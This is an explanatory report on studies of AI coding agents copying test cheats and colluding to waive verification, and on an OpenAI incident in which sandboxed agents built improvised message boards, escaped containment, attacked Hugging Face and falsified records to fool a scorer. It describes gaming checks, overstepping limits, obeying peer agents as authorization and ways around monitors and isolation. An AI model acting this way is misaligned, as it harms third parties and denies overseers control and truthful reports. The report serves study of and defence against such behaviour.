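A follow-up experiment traced the increase in cheating to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, although Vaid describes the cheating as spontaneous. Single agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team members with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. Being in a team therefore made little difference until the record contained something to copy.

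After that, 94 per cent of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. This comparison probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat. The teams produced these records themselves, and a team with a cheat in its record may have had a problem on which the model was more likely to cheat.

In a better test, Vaid planted zero, one, two or three accepted cheats in the record. The share of agents that cheated still rose sharply:

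| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Seeing an accepted cheat also made the other OpenAI models and two small open-weight models cheat more. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. With a sample of that size, its true rate of cheating could still be as high as about 4 per cent, far below the other models' rates.

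Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found that small open-weight models could induce reward hacking in stronger commercial ones. Vaid notes that Claude Opus 4.7 copied its teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did in that study. This result may not extend to other Claude models or other settings.

### Permission or a working method

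An agent that sees a cheat labeled as accepted may treat the label as permission, or it may learn from the code how to do something it would not have worked out for itself.

Vaid found evidence that approval increases copying, but that a working example is enough for many agents. When the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. A team that rejects a cheat should probably also remove it from the shared record, though Vaid did not test this.

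Agents also copied cheats more often when other agents had written them (48 of 84 cases) than when the experimenters had (11 of 84). Vaid does not establish why. Models may more readily adopt code that resembles their own. If so, copies of one model would be especially likely to pick up shortcuts from each other.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on new work. When they received a second problem with an empty record, 70 per cent of them cheated, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference shrank to 39 against 32 per cent. The notes did far less harm than in the memory experiments by Liang and colleagues, where the notes recorded a user's apparent permission.

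### How far one cheat travelled

Vaid's largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the previous code of six neighbours, without any labels. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that always submitted honest code, which left 191 free to choose.

On the first problem, where the planted honest agents gave no warnings, the share of free agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Overall, agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, against 2 per cent for the rest.

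About 21 agents (11 per cent of 191) cheated in the first round, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so at least 15 must have started some other way. Repeated failure may explain some of these cases. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, compared with none when the record was empty.

The choice of problem mattered even more. On a second problem, all 3,055 submissions followed the rule, even though those networks also contained a planted cheater. The rise from 11 to 30 per cent is therefore good evidence that cheating can spread through a network, but it doesn't show how fast a typical shortcut would spread.

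### When a warning works

Warnings from honest agents greatly reduced cheating, provided they came early and in the right place. In one experiment, where the record contained a cheat that wasn't labelled as one, 54 of 84 agents cheated. A message in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule reduced this to 18. A chat message from the agent that had cheated, recommending its approach, made no difference.

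The same kind of warning was much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. Despite the warning, 82 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 20 per cent when the cheat had no label. Placement also mattered, as a note above an honest agent's code had almost no effect in a record with an accepted cheat.

In the networks, the cheating rate after three rounds was 12 per cent with warnings and 30 per cent without them. When a record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two.

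These results help explain why DeepMind's whistleblowing agents achieved so little. By the time they noticed the exploit, the checker had already accepted false proofs and put them in the library. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests and giving honest agents a way to reverse an acceptance. DeepMind's agents had proposed a stronger check and asked for something close to a way to reverse acceptances.

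### Two agents that check each other's work

*Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, by Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang (September 2026), reports that shortcuts spread between agents without a planted cheat or a faulty checker. Two agents worked together for ten rounds. In each round, both completed a task, such as testing Python code or querying a database, and then decided whether to accept the other's work. The rule allowed an agent to accept only after reading the other's complete work log.

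The agents could not send the logs. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita reports that a log averaged 5,289 characters, while an agent could send at most 200 characters per message and 1,000 per round. An agent that followed the rule therefore had to reject everything.

The reward, however, favoured accepting a partner's work without the log. The pair received 10 points for each verdict that matched the true quality of the work. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) used the same game in *PROVE* and calculated the expected points. Let *p* be the probability that the partner's work is correct. Accepting it without the log earns 10*p* points on average, and rejecting it earns 10(1 − *p*). In their version *p* was 0.87, so accepting earned 8.7 points and rejecting 1.3. Since both agents give a verdict, the pair could expect 17.4 points a round if both accepted and 2.6 if both rejected.

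In the records Luo and colleagues describe, agents began by following the rule. After each rejection, they received a message that the verdict had been wrong, because the partner's work was usually fine. The agents wrote private notes after every round, in which they gradually loosened the rule. All 100 Claude Opus 4.6 agents in the original study wrote such a note before they first accepted work without the log, as did 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents.

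Shi, Zhang and Yang counted a round as collusive if both agents accepted. Across ten models, 93.6 per cent of the ten-round sequences contained at least one collusive round. According to Rzeczpospolita, 66 per cent of all rounds were collusive, and in 79 per cent of cases mutual acceptance became the norm.

### Agreement, imitation and silent convergence

The pairs came to disregard the rule in three ways. Some agreed to it openly, as in 90 per cent of Gemini 3.7 Flash's trials, where the agents noted that the log would not fit and arranged for both to accept. In other pairs, one agent took the risk and earned the points, and its partner then imitated it by lowering its own standard. This was typical of GPT-5.6 Luna, at 62.5 per cent. Finally, in 68 per cent of cases with Claude Opus 4.6, both agents separately concluded that they should disregard the rule, without discussing it.

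"Collusion" describes the open agreements well but the silent cases poorly. In the price experiment, a high price was profitable only if the other sellers kept to it too. In this game, each verdict is rewarded separately, so an agent gains by accepting regardless of what its partner does. Two agents with the same incentive and feedback can arrive at the same behaviour without cooperating.

How badly these agents behaved is also debatable. No agent could both follow the rule and approve good work, and most of the work they accepted was correct. But checking is meant to catch the work that is wrong, and with *p* at 0.87, two agents that accept everything will pass all of the 13 per cent that is.

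In one variation, the researchers rewarded acceptance itself, regardless of accuracy, and Gemini 3.7 Flash's collusion rate fell from 72 per cent to zero. This suggests that the agents were not simply trying to maximize their score. The model seems to have broken the rule only when it could justify doing so by treating accuracy as the real aim.

### What keeps it going, and what ends it

Changing the reward may not stop agents that have already started colluding. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, ran a shorter version of the game with three models. Pairs that never received a reward never colluded. Cahyono let other pairs collude, then told them the rewards had ended. They still accepted each other's unverified work in 56 per cent of rounds with GPT-6 Luna, 97 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 100 per cent with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Wiping both agents' memory ended the collusion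 in every case. These rates may be somewhat high, because Cahyono selected pairs that had started colluding within ten rounds.

Cahyono also replaced one member of a pair with a new agent. Without the reward, the newcomer never accepted unverified work, although its partner usually kept doing so. With the reward, collusion returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs, even though the newcomer was a model from a different company. This is a problem for Drexler's proposal to use varied systems as checks on one another, because variety offers less protection if every system receives the same reward for waiving the check.

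The most effective remedy was to make the rule possible to follow by ensuring that complete logs could fit through the channel. Agents that had been colluding then accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of deliberately faulty work.

A developer could instead penalise the acceptance of bad work, but Luo and colleagues show that the penalty is hard to set. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong rejection loses 1, and a wrong acceptance loses 1 + *λ*, where *λ* is the extra penalty. If *p* is the probability that the work is correct, accepting without evidence scores better on average than rejecting without evidence unless *λ* is at least (4*p* − 2)/(1 − *p*). That threshold is about 11 when *p* is 0.87 and 36 when *p* is 0.95. The penalty has to grow as the agents become more competent, because a blind acceptance is then more likely to be right.

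Luo and colleagues therefore trained a model with rewards that depend on the evidence. Without the full log, rejecting scored 0 and accepting scored −1. With the log, a correct verdict scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1. This training reduced collusion from 65 to 1 per cent of rounds, with no detectable drop in task success. When it had the log, the trained model accepted work as often as before. It also coped with a reworded rule and different message limits, but the researchers tested it only in this game.

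### Library, approval and reward

The behaviour spread through a different mechanism in each study, so cutting communication would help in some cases and not in others. In DeepMind's run, agents got a method from the library that they had not found themselves, and competition for the remaining problems gave them a reason to use it. Vaid's agents did not compete, but seeing an example changed what they did, especially when it was labelled as accepted. In Shi, Zhang and Yang's game, the agents already knew how to accept work. The shared reward gave both the same incentive, and their memory preserved their conclusions.

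Removing the library would probably have slowed the cheating in DeepMind's experiment, and hiding rejected submissions might have helped Vaid's teams. Stronger isolation between agents would do little to prevent silent convergence, because it doesn't depend on messages between them. A shared reward can push two agents towards the same behaviour without a communication channel, as shared weights can for two copies of a model.

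Agents do not always copy each other's shortcuts. Cahyono's newcomers worked beside a partner that accepted unverified work, but without the reward none of them copied it, whereas Vaid's agents copied readily. The most likely explanation is that Vaid's record contained a solution to a problem the agents were stuck on, while Cahyono's newcomers had nothing to gain from copying their partner.

These shortcuts didn't require the agents to divide the work, and they required little trust between agents because each could check that the shortcut worked.

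All three studies made honest success difficult or impossible. Some of DeepMind's problems were unsolved conjectures, one of Vaid's tests rejected every correct program, and nobody could send a complete log in the acceptance game. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The studies show that agents adopt shortcuts under this kind of pressure, but not how often such pressure arises in ordinary work. They also don't show that the agents shared a lasting aim beyond their immediate task.

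### Measuring collusion against the assigned goal

When two agents cooperate, an investigator needs to know whether they are working against their assigned job or just doing it well. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure this in simulated workplaces, where agents schedule meetings, allocate software tasks or transfer hospital patients. Each simulation uses an explicit formula to score the whole group's performance.

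The first measure, overall regret, is how far the group's score falls below the best score or its normal score. If a team normally scores 100 points but scores 88 when two members collude, the regret is 12 points.

The second measure, coalition advantage, shows who bears the loss. For each agent, the researchers calculate how many more points it could have earned by changing only its own choice. They average these missed points separately for the colluding agents and for everyone else, then subtract the colluders' average from the others'. If the two colluders each missed 2 points and the others each missed 7, the coalition advantage is 5.

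The researchers then gave two agents a secret channel without telling them to collude, and repeated the test with 19 models. The pair's advantage rose in 11 of them. The researchers call this unprompted collusion, but the count is weak evidence. If the channel had no effect and the advantage were equally likely to rise or fall with each model, it would rise in 11 or more about a third of the time. In one example in the paper, two agents used the channel to avoid choosing the same task, which is ordinary teamwork. Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of having an extra channel.

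When the pair was told to maximise its own combined reward, its advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models. In the hospital simulation, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared resources achieved their aims more reliably than coalitions of ordinary departments, so it makes sense to monitor such agents more closely.

Messages alone were unreliable evidence of collusion. When agents had the secret channel but no instruction to collude, an AI judge found clearly more suspicious messages in only 2 of the 19 models. Some agents planned to collude but then acted normally, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". An investigator who reads only the messages could therefore miss real collusion and raise false alarms about plans the agents never carried out. If two checkers converged on the same behavior without discussing it, their messages would contain no evidence of it.

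Measuring actions works only if the formula reflects what the operator wants. In the acceptance game, the pair's points rise when the agents break the rule, so a formula based on points would show an improvement. DeepMind's count of accepted proofs likewise rose from 37 to 71 while the agents were cheating. Measuring the damage there would require counting genuine proofs with a better checker than the one the agents had exploited.

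## OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated and built message boards

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart exchanged messages through a service for downloading software. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents made their own channel, whereas researchers in the experiments on shortcuts had mostly given their agents a library, a shared record or a message service.

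OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent must exploit a specific flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, with no direct internet access and no tool for contacting other agents.

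Most of the public evidence comes from two investigations, both released on 26 August. OpenAI carried out the first. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) summarises it, and a longer technical report gives the details. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) carried out the second, for which OpenAI let them read the agents' records, and report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

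### Notes in a shared package service

Agents often need to install software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch packages from Artifactory, an internal storage service. The sandboxes were separate, but they all relied on this service, which was not designed to hide one user's activity from another. A container in Claude Code has the same weakness if the user gives it access to a shared folder.

The first notes date from training, two months before the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 12 May an agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, and left a note in Artifactory asking for it. The next day, other agents exploring Artifactory found such notes and started to add their own. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login that allowed them to write files, so they did not have to break into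 anything.

By late May, agents were also using Artifactory to reach the internet, and on 26 June some gained administrator rights over it. Their traffic became so heavy that the service failed on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weaknesses it knew about, removed the shared login from new runs and started a fresh copy. This also wiped the message board, although that was not the purpose.

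An internal OpenAI team had already seen an agent using the board in late May. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to agents using Artifactory as an improvised message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or what the messages meant. They treated the outage as a security problem, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

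### New instances, same idea

New instances had rebuilt the board by 8 July, although the old messages were gone. OpenAI had trained the main model involved during the weeks when the first board existed, so the model's weights may have retained a tendency to look for notes and leave them, which wiping the board could not remove.

The agent that started the main new board called itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. After concluding that the task was impossible and noticing traces of other agents' downloads in Artifactory, it posted a short request for help where the others would see it. It did not know that other agents had started a smaller board about five hours earlier, so agents had the idea at least twice in one day.

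Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. The agents easily found one another because they all used Artifactory for ordinary work, and anyone who looked at the right list saw the messages. Agents began their messages with "zz", which put them at the top because the usual tool sorted entries in reverse alphabetical order.

Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 participating agents and over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, nearly 60 per agent. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small minority used the board. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and most of the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

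Agents got past the limits on their environment and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and obtained credentials and some private data. They also misused accounts and an application belonging to customers of other companies. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began took part in it.

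Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI received an alert about its own systems on 19 July and connected the two events the next day.

### Unsolved tasks and a check that did not exist

Before the incident, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

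This is strong evidence that agents turned to the board because they were stuck, but it does not prove that all 198 tasks were impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. Only 22 per cent had not been solved by any model, so models presumably got the flag by another route in some of the "solved" tasks. OpenAI also found that agents with a larger reasoning budget were more likely to use the board, since they had more time to look for alternatives after the obvious approaches failed.

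Within hours, agents had worked out from published material what the flags should be. OpenAI's version of ExploitGym checked only the flag, so they could simply have submitted them. But they had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a second check on whether the agent used the intended flaw, and they assumed that OpenAI would run it. They spent days trying to defeat that check, and the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

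The mistake gave agents with different tasks a common goal, because a way to fool the scorer would help all of them, whereas a solution to one task would help only the agents assigned to it. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack around its busiest hour for recruitment. The system labeled 97 as seeking access to the scorer or information about it, 89 as seeking solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as mentioning helping their peers. An agent could have several motives. The investigators did not check these labels closely.

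OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for answers online, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. The investigators think the scorer mattered more. Their explanation fits the scale of the cooperation better, because an agent looking only for its own answer has little reason to spend days on a project with hundreds of others.

### A handover and hundreds of assignments

Ten hours after the main board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes on what the group had tried, and the new agent took over. No human had told PHASEONE10841 to keep such notes, whereas the agents in Carlini's compiler project were told to.

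The successor became the group's most important organiser before the attack. It divided the work on fooling the scorer into several lines of research and sent hundreds of assignments, about 10 per cent of all those on the board while it was active. Other agents passed on parts of their assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the successor. This structure looks much like the planners and subplanners in Cursor's final design, except that no engineer had set it up.

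The agents also developed rules, using HOLD to ask others to pause, GO to give permission and VETO to block a proposal. When the main list of messages became too long, one agent created a mailbox for itself and announced it, but no other agent wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and the practice spread.

In one case, a file needed by a small team disappeared while the agent responsible for it was not responding. Another member had a copy but was not supposed to write to that location. It looked up how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, waited for objections and restored the file. The responsible agent later returned and thanked it.

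The group depended heavily on a few organisers. Early on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that an AI analysis had ranked as the most important coordinators of the attack. The investigators could not establish why they stopped. Activity fell sharply afterwards, although the group's failure to find anything useful about the scorer probably also contributed.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

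An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so a lone agent can never observe how the scorer treats that answer. Some agents tried to get around this by arranging for information about the scorer to reach the message board after they had stopped, where only agents that were still running could use it. One of these attempts revealed part of the command that OpenAI used to run the scorer.

Other experiments were likely to ruin the volunteer's own task. The successor appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressed them hard. One agent that hesitated was told that its sacrifice could save hundreds of others. It wrote that its "gut says don't throw away" the remaining budget, but decided to keep its promise.

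Many of the volunteers had little to lose, so these cases may be weaker evidence of loyalty between copies than they seem. They believed that the imaginary check would fail them whatever they did, because they had already seen the flag. But when its own turn came, the agent that first proposed reporting on the scorer judged that its more ambitious version put its task at too much risk, and deleted it minutes before submitting.

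Self-interest does not fully explain the agents' cooperation, since they routinely shared discoveries that brought them no benefit and rarely made explicit trades. The investigators looked for agents that took from the group without contributing and did not notice any. The free-riding that Olson described in large groups hardly arose, as Sotala had predicted for digital minds without self-interest.

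### Orders from strangers

Anybody could post on the board under any name, but agents often treated messages from other agents as instructions. One agent planned to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then paused when it recognised that its task did not cover this. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent dropped its objection and described the message as "authorization".

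The OpenAI agents had no equivalent of Claude Code's warning that a message from another session is not the user's approval. OpenAI also had not provided the board, so none of the company's rules for agent messages applied to it.

The agents eventually noticed the problem of identity. On 13 July, one of them accidentally posted as another and triggered an unintended action. Within hours, agents had adopted digital signatures, which let a reader verify that two messages come from the same sender. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published the keys needed to check their signatures and sent 429 signed messages.

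The signatures let a reader tell that an order came from the same agent as before, but not whether that agent had any right to give orders. At least one agent also acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### Blocked work and ignored requests

The agents sometimes came into conflict. One agent complained in a message that another's programs kept blocking its queue and that the other agent had ignored its requests to pause. Another agent found that someone had overwritten its files despite a HOLD. Vetoes worked only if others had time to respond, and one agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan before going ahead.

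Some experiments did lasting damage to the agents that ran them. Early on 9 July, one agent urged another to try to force its own environment to restart. The second agent said it would report back, but the others never heard from it again. They warned against repeating the test. Later, agents confidently predicted when the next wave of restarts would come, and at least one persuaded others to hurry their work by making a prediction that turned out to be wrong.

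By 13 July, the group had still not found a general way to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues nevertheless believe it reached several milestones that even a very long-running single agent probably could not have. They are less sure how much of the coordination was useful rather than distracting. The experiments on the scorer are the most convincing examples of useful coordination, because one agent had to stop running while others stayed to read the result.

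### Agents that refused or objected

Some agents read the board and left. One described the break-in as "clearly unethical" and declined to take part. Others joined the attack but refused particular actions. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access and invited the group to object. Another vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person to get past security), and the first agent complied.

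The veto shows that ethical limits could spread through the board as well as bad ideas, but it stopped only one email during a large break-in. Agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, but the investigators found that this rarely changed what they did. One agent reasoned that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part.

No agent tried to alert a human, though a search of all the transcripts found between three and six that considered it. One noted that there was no user to tell, and another that reporting exposed credentials was not its job. The whistleblowers in DeepMind's mathematics experiment had an official feedback channel. The lack of one here is only a possible explanation for the difference, since the models and tasks also differed, but it would be easy to test.

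### Did training in teamwork cause it?

OpenAI trains its models to work in groups. In some training tasks, an agent can use a collaboration tool to start a few subagents, give them work and exchange information with them. The research model behind most of the attack received training meant to improve its persistence and its collaboration with other agents.

OpenAI believes the models generalised from this training. An agent that has often earned rewards by sharing work through the official tool may look for another way to share when the tool is absent. In past training runs, OpenAI found rare cases where agents without the tool did this. Typically, one agent saved a note in a shared place for its own later use or to test the system. Another agent found the note, inferred that other agents were present and replied. Training then rewarded some of these exchanges, which made them more likely.

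OpenAI used an AI monitor to search the agents' written reasoning from one training run that contributed to the research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat during training, but the rate of serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI's shorter account includes the rise but omits the flat overall rate.

The rise in serious cases is decent evidence that training strengthened the behaviour, but much weaker evidence that training with the official tool started it. The rise could have come from agents learning to use improvised boards directly, without generalising from the tool, because a board existed during training and the answers on it could earn rewards. The flat total does not settle the question either, since the tool training might have had its effect before the measured period began.

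A better test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with the collaboration tool and one without, and give both a shared service where they could leave notes. OpenAI does not report such a comparison. Its evidence also covers only one training run, and OpenAI improved the monitor after the incident specifically to detect this kind of behaviour.

Anthropic's models have also improvised channels. They did so in the conflict over the Python program and in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, where agents turned a public code repository into a message board, as the law firm Steptoe notes. OpenAI's tool therefore cannot fully explain this behavior. Training in teamwork still might, if Anthropic's models had it too, but capable models may also improvise channels simply because doing so is useful.

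The plausible part of OpenAI's account is awkward for companies that sell orchestration. Their customers want models that share work well, but training models to do this might also make them worse at staying isolated from each other.

### What METR and Redwood Research could check

The independent investigators could not test this explanation. They and OpenAI had agreed on seven questions about the agents' actions, reasoning and collaboration between 26 June and 13 July. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, the planned remedies or OpenAI's handling of the incident. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that training in collaboration could explain why agents obeyed each other, but the investigators had no opportunity to look into this. They also did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

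The evidence about what the agents did is much better. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. On the earlier visits they had only about 285, which contained roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. OpenAI provided the larger set after the investigators told it that this was a limitation.

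To check whether the final set of transcripts was complete, the investigators drew 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agents that wrote them. They found the exact action that posted 93 of the messages and a likely author for six more. Given the sample size, the transcripts probably include the agents that wrote at least 95 per cent of all messages on the board. Some transcripts had gaps, so the investigators estimate that they saw a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity there.

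Both the transcripts and the way they were read call for more caution. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained actions that agents had falsified while testing ways to deceive the scorer. The investigators found only small, obvious examples, but a successful deception would be harder to find. Because most transcripts were extremely long, the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, and some of the attacking agents ran on that same model. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and in one case played down a plainly deceptive act.

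OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and it limited how much of the agents' reasoning the report quoted. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

The totals and the sequence of events are therefore fairly reliable. Judgements about motives and about how well the group worked are less reliable, and OpenAI is the only source for what in training caused the behaviour.

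### A message board on a German wiki

On 4 September 2026, nine days after the two reports, the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, described another message board. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reported that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had posted about 18,000 messages on DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers that anyone can edit. They used 3,700 names over six weeks.

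The number of names may differ from the number of agents, because an agent can use several names and different agents can choose the same one. Taken at face value, the figures give about five posts per name, compared with nearly 60 per agent in Artifactory. Reuters reported a lower total of more than 15,000 edits.

The wiki's message board developed in stages. The technology site tbreak reports that agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May and succeeded on 24 May. Willison's timeline begins with pages full of links. In June, agents started to address one another, pool answers and share ways around their restrictions. This resembles what OpenAI found in training, where one agent saved a note for itself and other agents discovered it, after which it became a means of contact.

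A human moderator cleaned up the pages on 2 June, but about 13,000 edits followed in the week from 16 June. On 19 June, the agents noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. They made backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ", which would be deleted last, and posted a notice telling other agents where to look. This gave the agents a way to find one another again after losing a meeting place. The activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

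Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes the agents as trading answers on a timed test. When agents face the same questions, trading answers divides the work between them. If ten agents each answer a different question and post the result, each can have all ten answers without any of them planning the work.

Anyone can check the text, names and times of the edits, so this evidence is more open than the Artifactory records. But public logs do not show the agents' reasoning or instructions, or which company was running them. The link to OpenAI rests largely on what the agents called themselves and on the researchers' inferences. Willison's explanation for the silence after 22 June, that OpenAI shut the agents down, is also an inference.

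An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the activity in Germany was unrelated to the Hugging Face incident and would not have belonged in a report on it. The spokesperson added that the company had acted in good faith, worked with outside experts and disclosed relevant incidents.

The researchers soon found agents on 12 more websites. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers believe these agents were separate from those behind the Hugging Face attack, because these had permission to use the web. In a sandbox without internet access, they would at least have had to find a way out. With web access, agents could communicate through any public page that accepts text, and nobody can block all of those pages.

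### An outlier or a tendency

OpenAI's technical report describes the Hugging Face incident as an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from peers. That may be true of the attack, but it doesn't describe the message boards well. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to create improvised boards since at least May, and the wiki suggests the same. If OpenAI is right that the wiki was unrelated, agents started boards in separate places within weeks of each other, which makes a single accident a less likely explanation.

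Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, also wrote the forecasting report from which Karnofsky took the figures for his argument from numbers. The joint report supports part of that argument. Hundreds of agents found each other, divided work and took risks for the group, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. But they did so mostly to pass a test, and the report presents no evidence of a lasting plan against humans.

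Clark draws the more worrying conclusion that more capable agents will increasingly create their own ways to communicate, and that this could make it easier for them to develop misaligned goals. The incident supports the first claim well. It also gives some support to the second, because some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect access and credentials that might be useful to the group. However, these aims grew out of the attempt to fool the scorer, and it is unclear whether they would have outlasted it.

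Other critics have focused on OpenAI's conduct. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's July announcement publicity first and an admission second. Fortune (2026) reported that after the wiki report, the New York politician Alex Bores asked whether OpenAI had deliberately withheld information from Congress and whether the case showed a need for mandatory rules. The August reports address part of Hutchins' complaint, since they are long, detailed and often embarrassing to the company, but they don't address Bores' questions, because outside researchers, not OpenAI, brought the wiki to public attention.

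### OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI designed its changes to isolation on the assumption that agents will break through some barriers. As of 26 August, it was requiring risky code to run in virtual machines, with network limits around each sandbox and independent limits around the whole cluster. It had removed Artifactory from the environment where the agents ran. It was also isolating, restricting or replacing other shared services, which addresses the weakness that made the message board possible.

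This should make it much harder for agents in separate sandboxes to contact each other. It will not help where agents need web access for their work, as on the wiki, so OpenAI has to rely on monitoring and training them in those cases.

OpenAI now requires an AI monitor to read the reasoning of all tool-using agents in training and testing if their model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible because the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing, even though they tried to falsify records of their actions. The monitor would be less useful against agents that disguised their reasoning.

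OpenAI is training models to respond to impossible tasks by saying the task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping. The 93 per cent figure suggests that this could remove much of the pressure that led agents to use the board. The instructions and software around a model also affect its behaviour. In preliminary tests, the rate at which a model attacked systems outside its task fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the setup it provides to customers. The tests did not measure whether agents would still contact each other.

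Trust between agents is the hardest part. OpenAI concedes that its agents were not careful about whom they worked with, and it is building training tasks to teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions and messages from unverified channels. But it also wants them to cooperate readily through the official tool. A model therefore has to recognise which channels are official, even in situations its training did not cover, and a persuasive message from a copy of itself may claim that permission has already been given. OpenAI's August reports include no results from this training.

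## The isolation that business customers ask for

OpenAI gave each agent its own sandbox but let all of them write to one package service, and about 1,200 of them used it to exchange messages. A vendor that hosts agents for competing businesses has to prevent this kind of contact. Microsoft sells such hosting in its Foundry service, and Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells it as Amazon Bedrock AgentCore. In both, the customer supplies the agent's code and chooses a model, and the vendor supplies the computers, sandboxes and sign-in checks. Microsoft made Foundry's hosted agents generally available in July 2026.

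### What the two services keep apart

Both services normally start a separate virtual machine for each session. The vendors use "session" to mean the sandbox and its saved files, so a session can outlast a single run of a model. Each virtual machine has its own operating system, so an agent that breaks out of its program is still on a simulated computer that holds nobody else's files. Microsoft (2026) stressed this isolation when it announced the public preview in April, contrasting it with weaker designs that run sessions as separate processes on one system.

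Microsoft's *Manage hosted agent sessions* and AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* describe most of the default arrangements:

| Boundary between | Foundry hosted agents | AgentCore |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Callers need a role in the customer's project | Agent code cannot reach other customers' workloads |
| Users of one customer | Foundry reads the user's identity from the sign-in | The customer's application must match users to sessions |
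| Sessions | One virtual machine each, with files saved for up to 30 days | One small virtual machine each, with files lost at the end unless the customer adds storage |
| Agents' credentials | One identity for each deployed agent | One role for each agent's runtime |
| Stored memories | Divided by a key, such as the user's identity | In a separate service, AgentCore Memory |

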